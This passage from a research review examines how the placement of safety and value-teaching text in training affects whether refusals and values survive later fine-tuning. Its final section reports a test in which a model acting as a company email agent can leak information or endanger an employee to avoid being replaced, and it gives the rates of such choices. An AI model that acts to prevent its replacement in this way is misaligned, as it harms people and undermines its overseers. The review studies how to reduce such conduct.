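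The elasticity formula of Ji and colleagues does not account for order, so it predicts the same losses for both copies. Ordinary forgetting explains the result better. The web-text window ran at nearly four times the learning rate of SFT and could easily have overwritten what the safety text had changed, while SFT, at its lower rate, left most of it in place. On this reading, how well the effect of safety text lasts depends on how much training, at what learning rate, comes between it and the stage that erodes refusals, and the end of pretraining is not special in itself.

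If that reading is right, safety text placed only in midtraining might lose its effect before SFT begins. In Olmo 3, midtraining is followed by another 50 billion tokens of long-context training, a hundred times the size of the final window in this study, so the developer might also need to include safety text in the long-context data.

The order control fits reasonably well with the view that late placement is fine-tuning with different data. But Lu and colleagues didn't insert the safety text after SFT or compare it with extra refusal examples in the SFT or DPO data. If extra examples protected refusals as well, they would take much less compute.

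### Protection fades as the window shrinks relative to earlier training

At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, the 500-million-token window equals about 1% of the preceding training data, which is an unusually large share. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later checkpoints of the same run with the same window size.

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of them | Protection (points) |
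|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4.001 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 |

The 9.1 figure differs from the earlier 8.2 because these figures include the overlapping test questions. The 3.0 figure is indistinguishable from zero because its standard deviation across the three runs is 4.5 points.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the dose relative to prior training determines the size of the effect. As evidence, they returned to the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shrank the window. A window of 50 million tokens, about 0.1% of prior training, still had a clear effect, while one of 5 million tokens, about 0.01%, had almost none.

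These two comparisons don't isolate relative dose, however. In the first, the later models are also much better trained and lose fewer refusals to begin with. After DPO, the web-text model from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused 99.7% of the AdvBench requests, 70.9% of those in BeaverTails and 84.7% of the unsafe ones in XSTest, which left almost no room for improvement on AdvBench. In the second comparison, the absolute number of safety tokens shrinks along with the relative dose. Both sets of results would also fit if protection depended on the absolute number of safety tokens and on how mature the model is.

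The plasticity window that Liu and colleagues found for code suggests another explanation. The checkpoint at 49 billion tokens is very early in a run of 4 trillion, so the safety text may have worked there because the network was still easy to shape, and failed later because that period had passed. If so, the experiment tests the effect of early exposure as well as that of the last data before SFT.

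Training the 504-billion-token checkpoint on about 5 billion tokens of safety text would help explain why the protection is low. If the protection depends on relative dose, it should return to about 9 points. If the model has become too mature, or has too few refusals left to lose, the protection should stay low.

Results from other late-placement studies suggest that a rule based on relative dose does not hold generally. The Tice model with documents in the last 1% was trained on 500 million tokens of them after about 550 billion tokens of other text, a dose of 0.09%. That is close to the dose at which the protection became indistinguishable from zero, yet the documents still cut misaligned choices after post-training by more than half. However, the studies measured different behaviours, and Tice and colleagues used three times the learning rate.

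O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found that a still smaller relative dose worked, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a base model with 120 billion weights on documents saying that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special context, marked by a newly invented token. They then gave the model ordinary SFT and fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the token present. When they tested it without the token, its rate of harmful advice was about 31 points lower than in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, and its misalignment on other tests was about 20 points lower.

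The documents totaled 300 million tokens and were mixed with an equal amount of replay. A model of that size has presumably read many trillions of tokens, so the documents would make up less than 0.01% of its training data. However, the method was unreliable and did not carry over well to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. Telling the model in the fine-tuning prompts to give bad advice worked at least as well.

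### More refusals, but not clearly less harm

The safety-text model also kept refusing harmless requests. OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive caution, includes a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and a set of toxic ones. Compared with the web-text model, the safety-text model kept 13.5 points more of its refusals on the harmless set and 11.3 points more on the toxic set. It apparently kept a general tendency to refuse without being better at distinguishing when refusal is right. In Pythia, the two models refused harmless requests equally often after DPO, so the extra refusals of harmless requests aren't inevitable.

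Lu and colleagues also ran the answers through WildGuard, a classifier that detects both refusals and harmful responses. The results confirmed the difference in refusals but showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the models. This may be because a model this small and briefly trained can't help much with anything dangerous, so its answers do little harm even when it fails to refuse. If so, a larger model might show a clearer benefit, but nobody has tested that with this method.

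Other drawbacks were small. The safety-text model averaged 0.9 points lower across four ability tests, and the gap was already there before DPO.

The benefit also depends on how damaging post-training is. When Lu and colleagues reduced the DPO learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, both models' refusal rates fell less. The safety-text model's rate still fell less than the other's, but it had started lower, and the two finished with similar rates. A developer who can use gentler preference training may get most of the same protection from that alone.

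There is also little sign of a broader disposition. Lu and colleagues tested for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and for various personality traits and values. The ranking of the six copies on sycophancy changed with the scoring method, and the other tests showed no consistent direction. The researchers describe the effect as specific to refusals. It looks more like a slower-fading habit than a change in values.

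### What 1% would mean for a frontier model

If the relative-dose rule holds for refusals, 500 million tokens would be negligible in a large modern run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion pretraining tokens for its larger model. A final window of 500 million tokens would be 0.0015% of that total, about an eighth of the smallest share at which Lu and colleagues found that the effect had already disappeared. A 1% window would need 330 billion tokens, roughly 1,500 times the size of their safety corpus.

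One percent of pretraining is a lot of text, but not an impossible amount. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models, had 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 1.9 trillion of midtraining. One percent of its pretraining is 151 billion tokens, which would fit into midtraining and take up about 8% of it. Its developers generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, so producing the safety documents would be a modest addition. Giving up 8% of midtraining might be harder to accept, because developers use that phase to build up reasoning, coding and tool use. The order control also suggests spreading the safety text through all four midtraining stages, or at least including it in the last.

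The rule may not hold at that scale, because it comes from one family of models with a billion weights. Baines and colleagues found that 190 million tokens could steer a model of about 110 billion weights, although a little contrary fine-tuning data overrode their effect. Anthropic reports that training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved its alignment, and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Like the inoculation study, these studies measured whether a behaviour taught by the documents remained at the end. Nobody has yet published the comparison that Lu and colleagues made for a large, fully pretrained model, using two models that refuse equally often after SFT and differ only in the text they were trained on just before it.

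## Target data mixed into pretraining or saved for fine-tuning

Several studies control placement more tightly than the experiments with safety text and AI stories. They use music, chemistry, code and instructions rather than text about values, so they show how placement affects learning and forgetting in general, but not whether it affects dispositions the same way. They mostly score models by their loss on unseen text from the target subject, where lower is better, because the models are small and do little better than chance on many tests.

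### The same music text, split between two stages

Feng and colleagues studied a setup in which a developer pretrains a model on general web text and then trains it on a target dataset, and a customer later fine-tunes it on different data. They measured how much of the target subject the model retained after the customer's fine-tuning. Their main models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. In the central experiment, the target dataset was music text and the customer's data was 200 million tokens of chemistry.

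Every model in this experiment saw each music token exactly once. The researchers mixed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the music into pretraining and saved the rest for a second stage dedicated to music. With 300 million music tokens and a 25% share, for example, the model saw 75 million spread through pretraining and 225 million in the second stage.

Saving all the music for the second stage gave the lowest music loss at the end of that stage, but after the chemistry training, models that had seen some of the music during pretraining did better. This held with 30, 150 and 300 million tokens of music, and the amount of data can't explain it.

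Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split of the target data between pretraining and fine-tuning lies between the extremes. But they also write that retention improved consistently as the share in pretraining rose. For retention alone, the best share would therefore be 100%. The two statements are consistent if "best" means a compromise between learning the music well at first and retaining it later.

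The experiment varied more than the timing of the music data. During pretraining, the music was mixed with much more web text, while the second stage used music alone and a new learning-rate schedule. No model was trained on music mixed with web text only near the end of pretraining.

In another experiment, the researchers trained every model on the music until its music loss stopped improving, regardless of how much music it had already seen. Early exposure made almost no difference to the music loss before the chemistry training, but it still reduced how much the models forgot during that training. As with safety text placed just before fine-tuning, the benefit did not show at first.

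The researchers also varied the learning rates and other settings, then compared how well each approach could balance keeping the old subject with learning the new one at its best. In models with 135 million weights, early exposure improved this trade-off for both music and instruction-following.

In a model with a billion weights, mixing target data into pretraining still helped with music and with Tülu 3, a modern instruction dataset that includes some safety examples. It didn't noticeably help the model retain FLAN, an older instruction dataset. Of the data in these studies, instruction data is the most similar to what would be used to train an assistant's conduct, so these mixed results matter more for alignment than the clear benefit for music.

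### Why a feature at zero stays at zero

To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network, which simply multiplies its input by two matrices of weights. What the network learns splits into independent features. Some are the same in all three stages and don't matter to the argument. Others appear in every dataset but need different values in each. For example, "bar" is a unit of pressure in chemistry and a group of beats in music. Specialised features, such as the notation for a key change, appear only in the target data.

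The network can get better at music by adjusting shared features or by learning specialised ones. Chemistry training then overwrites the adjustments to the shared features but doesn't change the specialised ones, because chemistry text never activates them and so they receive no gradient.

But the network has to learn the specialised features first, and linear networks learn strong features before weak ones. A feature with strength $\beta$ in the target data has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$ when the target data is a fraction $\alpha$ of the mix. For example, if the target data is music and makes up 1% of the text, a feature of strength 10 has an effective strength of 0.1. With no music in the mix, its effective strength is 0.

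Let $w$ be the feature's weight in each of the two layers, so that the network represents the feature with strength $w^2$. In simplified form, each training step changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = 2\eta\,\alpha\,w\,(\beta - w^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $w$ is zero, the change is zero, however large $\beta$ is. The gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weight as a factor, so when both weights are zero neither can start to grow. Feng and colleagues treat any specialised feature that pretraining didn't learn as exactly zero. Post-training then can't create it and has to distort the shared features instead, and the customer's fine-tuning later overwrites those.

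Now suppose the weight starts at 0.001, the learning rate is 0.001 and pretraining takes 50,000 steps. While $w$ is small, each step multiplies it by about $1 + 2\eta\alpha\beta$. With music at 1% of the mix, this factor is 1.0002, which would compound to about 22,000 over the run, more than enough for the feature to reach full strength. With music at 0.1%, the weight grows only 2.7 times, and the feature is still negligible when pretraining ends.

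Two assumptions in the formal proof conflict. The first is that at some mixing fraction the specialised features have a greater effective strength than the shared ones. The second is that each shared feature is stronger in the target data than in general text by more than $2\beta$. That difference alone gives a shared feature an effective strength above $2\alpha\beta$, compared with $\alpha\beta$ for a specialised one, so the first assumption cannot hold if the second does. The theorem that models with early exposure forget less requires both assumptions, but the argument about zero features does not.

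### What this implies for the last 1% to 10% of pretraining

Taken literally, Feng and colleagues' model implies that adding data only near the end of pretraining works no better than fine-tuning. After 90% or 99% of a run without music, the specialised feature is exactly zero, and no later data can create it. This is my inference, because they don't apply the model to data mixed in that late.

But networks rarely contain exact zeros, and fine-tuning does teach models new things. The analysis itself starts pretraining from small, nonzero weights. The answer changes if the feature is still at 0.001 when training on music begins. Every row in the table except the second has the same total amount of music.

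| When the music appears | Share of the mix | Steps | Growth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 1% | 50,000 | 22,000 times |
| Throughout | 0.1% | 50,000 | 2.7 times |
| Last 10% | 10% | 5,000 | 22,000 times |
| Last 1% | 100% | 500 | 20,000 times |
| Last 10%, learning rate falling to zero | 10% | 5,000 | 150 times |

On this reading, concentrating the target data makes up for starting late. Its effect depends on the share of target data multiplied by the learning rate, summed over all steps, so late data is at a disadvantage only because the learning rate usually falls during training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) has the same sum in a different theoretical model, where it determines how much of the target data's distinctive content a network learns if there is no noise in training.

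By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning could build the specialised feature if it ran long enough at a high enough learning rate. The theory's sharp distinction between pretraining and post-training therefore comes from assuming an exact zero. In this model, a midtraining stage with a high learning rate should behave like pretraining, but a stage that puts most of its documents near the end of the learning-rate decay should have much less effect.

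### Spread through 200 billion tokens

Another team tested what it calls specialised pretraining, which includes the fine-tuning data as a small share of the pretraining data. It trained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, of which 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% were music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each subject had only about 300 million tokens of text, so a 5% share meant repeating that text about 33 times. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same subject until the loss on unseen text stopped falling.

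The table compares the best results of specialised pretraining with those of ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. An ordinary model with 3 billion weights does better than the smaller model, and the last column shows how much of that gap the smaller model closed by seeing the subject early.

| Subject | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to the larger model closed |
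|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

A 2% reduction in loss can match the gain from using a much larger model. On proofs, the smaller model did better than the one with three times as many weights. Models that saw the target data during pretraining also kept more of their general knowledge during fine-tuning.

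The models with early exposure saw the subject many more times in total, but the team had already fine-tuned the other models for as long as it helped. After about five passes over the data, those models began to overfit. They were memorising the training examples, so their loss on unseen text rose, and more passes at the end would have made them worse.

Mixing the music with web text seems to make so much repetition safe in pretraining, because the web text also constrains the weights. During fine-tuning, only the music constrains them. The model that had already been trained on the music 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than the model being trained on it for the first time.

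This protection has limits, and in one case late placement worked better. When the team cut the music to 30 million tokens, including it throughout a long run helped less and could even hurt. The team then took an ordinary model after 180 billion tokens of pretraining and mixed in the music at 1% for only the last 20 billion. After fine-tuning, this model did better than the ones with music throughout. With 3 million tokens of music, even the late version overfitted badly.

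The team attributes the exception to excessive repetition, but that may not fully explain it. One percent of 20 billion tokens is 200 million, or about seven passes over the small dataset. The team also tried a 0.1% share throughout pretraining, which comes to the same 200 million tokens. So the late version apparently beat a spread-out version with the same amount of music data, perhaps because the exposure was more recent or more concentrated.

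The late version also had a favourable learning rate. The team used a schedule planned for 2 trillion tokens and stopped after 200 billion, so the rate was still within about 3% of its peak, whereas in a real annealing stage it would have been falling towards zero. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that models tolerate fewer repetitions when the learning rate starts to decay earlier, possibly because they fit individual examples more closely at a low rate. If a small set of alignment documents is repeated many times during annealing, the model might therefore overfit sooner than this result suggests.

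The experiment behind the exception also didn't test which model would best retain the subject through unrelated training. Its last stage was more training on the same music, so it measured which model was the best starting point for learning the subject.

### Can replay replace early exposure?

If early exposure works because the target data is diluted, a developer might get the same benefit by mixing general text into fine-tuning, which is called replay. The specialised-pretraining study tested this for music, with replay making up 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data. Replay slowed overfitting but didn't make up for the lack of early exposure. A model with no early exposure and 10% replay still did much worse than one with early exposure and no replay.

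A likely reason is that replay doesn't change the model that fine-tuning starts from. A model that has seen little music has more to learn from a small dataset before it overfits, and early exposure reduces how much it has left to learn. The team suspects that the two kinds of mixing have different effects inside the network, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, varied replay and early exposure together. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, with 4 million tokens of the target subject. They scored each schedule by data efficiency. A score of 2 means the baseline, which put all the target data at the end without replay, would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

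| Target data | Best result with replay alone | Best result with early exposure allowed too | Share of the gain from replay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 | 100% |
| Maths | 1.85 | 2.49 | 67% |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 | 46% |

The last column compares the gains on a logarithmic scale. Replay fully substituted for early exposure on code, but gave less than half the gain on instructions. It made little difference when three-quarters of the target data was already in pretraining.

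These scores measure how well the models learned the target. The evidence that replay helps models retain it through later training is weaker. Feng and colleagues found that retention improved in their smaller models when general text made up 1% of the second stage, whether or not those models had early exposure. In the models with a billion weights, replay at 1% or 10% did little to improve retention of the target subject, though it helped preserve general knowledge. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, worked better at that size. It improved retention well beyond the baseline without any early exposure, and combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best results.

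Alignment documents added late in pretraining are usually already mixed with replayed pretraining data, as in the Baines and Tice experiments. The replay results suggest that this mixing should help models learn the documents, but they do not suggest that it makes up for leaving the documents out earlier in pretraining.

### Midtraining as a starting point for fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues explain midtraining as a bridge between general text and the fine-tuning data. They trained models with 70 million to a billion weights on 128 billion tokens, mixing in specialised data partway through, then fine-tuned them on small datasets.

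The benefit of midtraining depended on its data closely matching the fine-tuning data. In the largest model, midtraining on code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while midtraining on maths, instructions or better web text left it almost unchanged. Midtraining on maths lowered the loss on school maths problems from 0.942 to 0.851 and also reduced forgetting of general text. For the smallest models, a simple comparison of word frequencies predicted much of the benefit. The closer the midtraining data was to the fine-tuning data, relative to ordinary web text, the more it helped.

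Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much fine-tuning can damage what a model learned in pretraining. Let $J_P$ be the loss on general text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning task. Let $g_k$ and $h_k$ be the gradients of these two losses after $k$ steps of fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\theta_K$ the model after $K$ steps, then

$$J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0) \;\le\; -\eta \sum_{k<K} g_k \cdot h_k \;+\; \eta\,L_P\,\bigl(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{*}\bigr)$$

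The left side is forgetting, meaning the rise in loss on general text. The first term on the right measures conflict through the product $g_k \cdot h_k$, which compares the directions in which the weights should move for general text and for the new task. The term lowers the limit on forgetting if the two directions agree, which makes the product positive, and raises it if they oppose each other.

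The second term measures effort, and its bracket is the gap between the model's starting loss on the new task and the lowest possible loss, $J_T^{*}$. The constant $L_P$ describes how quickly the slope of the general-text loss can change, and $\eta$ is the fine-tuning learning rate. Midtraining affects the formula only through the starting point $\theta_0$. If midtraining cuts the gap in half, the effort term also falls by half.

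The formula gives only an upper limit on how much general text a model forgets, and it assumes that fine-tuning takes small steps on smooth losses. For alignment, the question is whether models forget the alignment data. The algebra still works if $J_P$ is the loss on alignment documents and $J_T$ the loss on later training. The documents' effect should then last best when the model has little left to learn from the later training and that training doesn't conflict with the documents. Nobody has tested this reading, but it fits the common finding that contrary examples do far more damage than unrelated ones.

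Liu and colleagues then compared a mix with a full switch to specialised data. For code, the mixed version was 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, and the switched version was 100% code from 83 billion. These are the losses for the models with 160 million weights after fine-tuning on Python:

| Training before fine-tuning | Loss on Python | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
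| 20% code, from 12.6 billion tokens | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% code, from 83 billion tokens | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The mix was better on both measures, and also for maths at this size. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping some general text is better than switching completely. However, the mixing also started much earlier than the switch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The switched model saw about twice as much code, 45 billion tokens against 23 billion, but at a far lower learning rate. Weighting each code token by its learning rate, as a fraction of the peak rate, gives about 5 billion tokens for the switched model and 11.5 billion for the mixed one.

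They also compared activations inside the models. Activations in models with code midtraining changed less during fine-tuning, especially in the last layer. But after fine-tuning, activations were very similar with or without midtraining. This supports the idea that midtraining gives fine-tuning a better starting point more than the idea that it makes a lasting difference to the network.

### The plasticity window and the learning rate

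In models with 70 and 160 million weights, Liu and colleagues began adding code to the training data at different points between 12 and 105 billion tokens, with code making up 10% to 80% of the data from then on. An 80% share gave the best results when code was added early, but it was much worse than a 10% share when code was added at 105 billion tokens.

The paper's proposed explanation is a plasticity window, in which representations become harder to change as training goes on. The paper's mathematics assumes that each update has no more effect than the one before it, and doesn't derive the loss of plasticity.

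The learning rate also fell throughout the run. It was close to its peak at 12.6 billion tokens, about a third of the peak at 84 billion and about a tenth at 105 billion. This matters for the comparison that Liu and colleagues offer as evidence that a higher share of target data can't make up for a late start. The results got worse from the first row of this table to the last. The last two columns are calculated from the published schedule.

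| Code starts at | Share of code | Code tokens | Code tokens weighted by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion | 1.5 billion |

The higher shares made up for the late start in token counts, but not when tokens are weighted by learning rate. The weighted amount falls by half in the last row, which could explain much of the decline there without any stiffening. The weighted amounts in the first two rows are almost equal, so they can't explain the difference between those rows.

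It also can't explain why 80% code did worse than 10% at the latest start, since the model with 80% got eight times as much code at the same learning rates. The network may need a high enough learning rate to adjust to a sudden change of data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) conjectures this to explain a similar result. Index's developers increased the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling along a cosine curve, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

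The strongest evidence that the learning rate matters comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*. Its main experiments took a model with 630 million weights, already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of maths. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, mixing the maths in earlier gave a lower final maths loss than saving it for a pure maths stage at the end. When the learning rate stayed constant, the pure maths stage gave the lowest loss. The model had been trained for equally long in both cases, so the reversal can't be explained by models becoming harder to change as they train.

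That experiment covers only the last tenth of training, so plasticity could still decline over longer periods. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning causes more forgetting the longer a model has been pretrained. The researchers also tested whether learning-rate decay increases the curvature of the loss around the weights, which might cause the increased forgetting, but the test's 2,000 steps were probably too few to tell.

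Important data sometimes works best before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured a finished model's loss on the data from each point in its own training. Good data worked best when placed where that loss was lowest, which depends on the optimiser settings and the learning-rate schedule.

Kotha and Liang compared fine-tuning with late placement in pretraining, putting all the target data at the end in both cases. For fine-tuning, they finished pretraining, reset the optimiser and started a new learning-rate schedule. For late placement, they used a single schedule that kept the learning rate high and lowered it only in the last 10% of training. The single schedule was 9.9 times as data-efficient for code, 6.4 times for maths and 2.8 times for instructions. Kotha and Liang think the main reason is that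 it avoids resetting the optimiser and raising the learning rate again.

So training on data at the end of an unfinished run can teach a model much more than fine-tuning a finished model on the same data. This suggests that annealing and fine-tuning do differ, but because of the optimisation schedule, not because the network can learn some things only before pretraining ends. The evidence also covers only how well the models learned, not how long they remembered.

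### What carries over to dispositions

The effects of the learning rate should carry over to alignment data best, because they depend more on how training works than on what the text is about. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the target data entered and lowering it only during the last 10% to 40% of training on that data. A developer could try the same with alignment documents. Many alignment experiments use a schedule chosen for other reasons, or one that restarts on a finished model, so their results may partly reflect the schedule.

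Early exposure may protect a general disposition, such as honesty, less well than it protects knowledge of music. In the linear model, specialised features survive because later training never activates them. Training on chemistry text, for example, would not activate features for musical notation. But post-training shapes how an assistant behaves, and honesty matters in almost every reply, so post-training would keep strengthening or weakening it regardless of when the model first learned it.

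A disposition for unusual situations is more like the music case, because ordinary conversations and maths problems rarely raise the question of whether an AI's successor should share its values. The Tice questions were about such situations, and the model given documents throughout training kept more of its advantage than the models given them late, although it also received eleven times as many.

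The problem of features stuck at zero probably matters less for dispositions, because a base model has already learned about honest and dishonest characters from web text. Feng and colleagues found some evidence that a model retains fine-tuning better when the base model was already familiar with the material. They trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model further on chemistry and measured how much worse it got on 50,000 of its original instruction examples. Among examples that the fine-tuned model had predicted equally well, it forgot about a quarter as much on those already familiar to the base model as on less familiar ones.

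This is a correlation within one model, and it doesn't show when in pretraining the content became familiar. If familiarity is what counts, documents placed in the last 1% of pretraining might provide it just as well as documents spread over the whole run.

Results also differ on which subjects benefit most from early exposure. The specialised-pretraining team found larger gains for material further from the pretraining text. In a translation experiment, the gain from including translated sentences early rose from about 2% to 5% as the researchers removed Japanese text from the rest of pretraining. Liu and colleagues likewise found the largest benefits for code and maths. But in Kotha and Liang's experiments, early exposure didn't help with code, the subject furthest from web text, and helped most with instructions, the closest. Alignment documents are mostly ordinary English prose, so they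 should benefit little from early exposure if the first pattern holds and a lot if the second does.

Loss on unseen text is also a poor measure of a model's dispositions. It averages over every token, while a choice between reporting an error and hiding it may depend on only a few. A model could therefore behave very differently with hardly any change in its average loss. It could also predict stories about honest AI 2% better without any change in behavior.

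None of these studies followed the target data with preference training or reinforcement learning. In a conference presentation of their work, Liu and colleagues list reinforcement learning and larger models among the open questions.

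## Teaching values by documents or by example conversations

If documents teach values better than conversations do, part of any advantage of placing alignment data at the end of pretraining, rather than in SFT, may come from the data's format instead of its timing. Several 2026 studies taught models values through documents, and some compared documents with conversations. All of them used models that had already finished pretraining, so their results are better evidence about format than about the end of pretraining.

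### Compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* compares the two formats directly. The researchers chose concern for animals because ordinary alignment training barely addresses it, so any change is easier to trace to the new data. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished Meta assistant with 8 billion weights, on about 2,500 documents and another on about 2,500 short conversations.

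Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents from a template that varied the institution, the subject and the line of argument. One document is a memo to a city planning commission that cites invented research in which helpful, harmless and honest AI systems develop empathy for non-human beings. The documents present animal welfare as something that competent institutions and AI assistants naturally consider, and never tell the reader to care about animals. In the conversations, a user asks a question, such as whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer cruel treatment, and the assistant answers sympathetically.

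The test has 26 questions. In one, a marine biologist has discovered the Klyr, an invented creature that lives on deep-sea vents, and wonders whether to bring dozens of them back to the lab. Another model marks each answer on points such as whether it considers the animals' interests and offers less harmful alternatives. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on ordinary conversations that had nothing to do with animals, and tested them again. These are the scores in per cent:

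| Unrelated conversations since | Trained on documents | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The advantage of documents shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to half a point, which was not statistically significant. These numbers fit the paper's abstract, which reports that the advantage disappeared, better than its conclusion, which describes document training as more robust to later fine-tuning.

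The documents still had some effect. In a separate experiment, the control model was trained on documents about urban density instead. After 5,000 unrelated conversations, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. If scores are comparable across the two experiments, models trained on either format scored roughly 7 to 11 points higher for compassion than the control.

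The gap closed at the end mainly because the model trained on conversations improved by 10 points while learning from data without animals in it. The researchers suspect this was due to the structure of the two conversation datasets. One possibility is that the animal conversations, whose answers averaged only 74 tokens, taught the model to write answers too short to include many of the considerations that earn marks. Ordinary instruction data may then have taught it to write longer answers, which showed what it had already learned. If so, the first test understated the effect of the conversations.

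The comparison was also uneven. The documents supplied 27 times as many tokens that counted towards the loss, and only the documents claimed that AI assistants care about animals. The Gemini model that wrote the documents also served as the judge. When the researchers had three models write documents from one template, Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast's. They think Gemini's broad training in following instructions may explain this, but a judge biased towards its own style would produce the same ranking. Either way, changing which model wrote the documents affected the score more than changing the format did after training on 2,500 unrelated conversations.

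The claim about AI assistants seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the researchers trained the base version of Llama on 5,400 documents that either attributed compassion to AI assistants or promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The documents about AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate. Ordinary SFT then greatly reduced the effect, while reinforcement learning did not. The researchers suggest that their results faded faster than those of Tice and colleagues because they had started from models that were already assistants. That can't be the whole explanation, since this experiment started from a base model.

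### The same cheese conversations after different documents

The animal study compares documents and conversations as alternatives, while *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) combines them. (This is not the Li team that inserted safety judgements into pretraining text.) A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues train a model first on documents that discuss the spec, then on conversations in which an assistant follows it.

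The method is meant to control what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Li and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with fine-tuning data in which an assistant expresses preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The assistant might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or for no general reason.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but fine-tuned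 on ordinary instruction data instead of the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

This is the best illustration of the claim that documents change what later examples teach. But the final difference between the two models doesn't prove it, because documents praising affordability could make a model favour cheap things without any help from the cheese. The test is whether documents and conversations together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues express this as

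$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{conversations}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

where each $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value after the training named. Suppose a model without either kind of data favours the affordable item 50% of the time. Conversations alone raise this to 55% and documents alone to 60%. If the two simply added up, the model with both would reach 65%. If it reaches 80% instead, $I$ is 15 points, and the documents have changed what the model learned from the conversations.

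Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and obtained 12 values of $I$. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had a strong interaction for American values and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo had the reverse. In three models, the documents about American values had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues did not have all of the original data, and they trained each model only once, whereas Li and colleagues used four runs. Still, the interaction looks real in some models but too unreliable to count on.

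### From single answers to an agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious behaviour. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. The alignment conversations are much simpler, each with one question and one answer, no tools, and nothing at stake for the model.

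The spec for this experiment explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify bad means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The comparison model was trained on the same alignment conversations, including written reasoning before each answer, but no documents. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices that Li and colleagues reported for two models with 32 billion weights, and the percentage Baines and colleagues found when they retested the released versions.

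| Training | Qwen2.5, reported | Qwen2.5, retested | Qwen3, reported | Qwen3, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Alignment conversations | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Documents, then alignment conversations | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

Adding the documents made a large difference on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, the conversations accounted for most of the effect, and in the retest the documents removed only another 3 points. Baines and colleagues also found that a small share of contrary conversations weakened the result.

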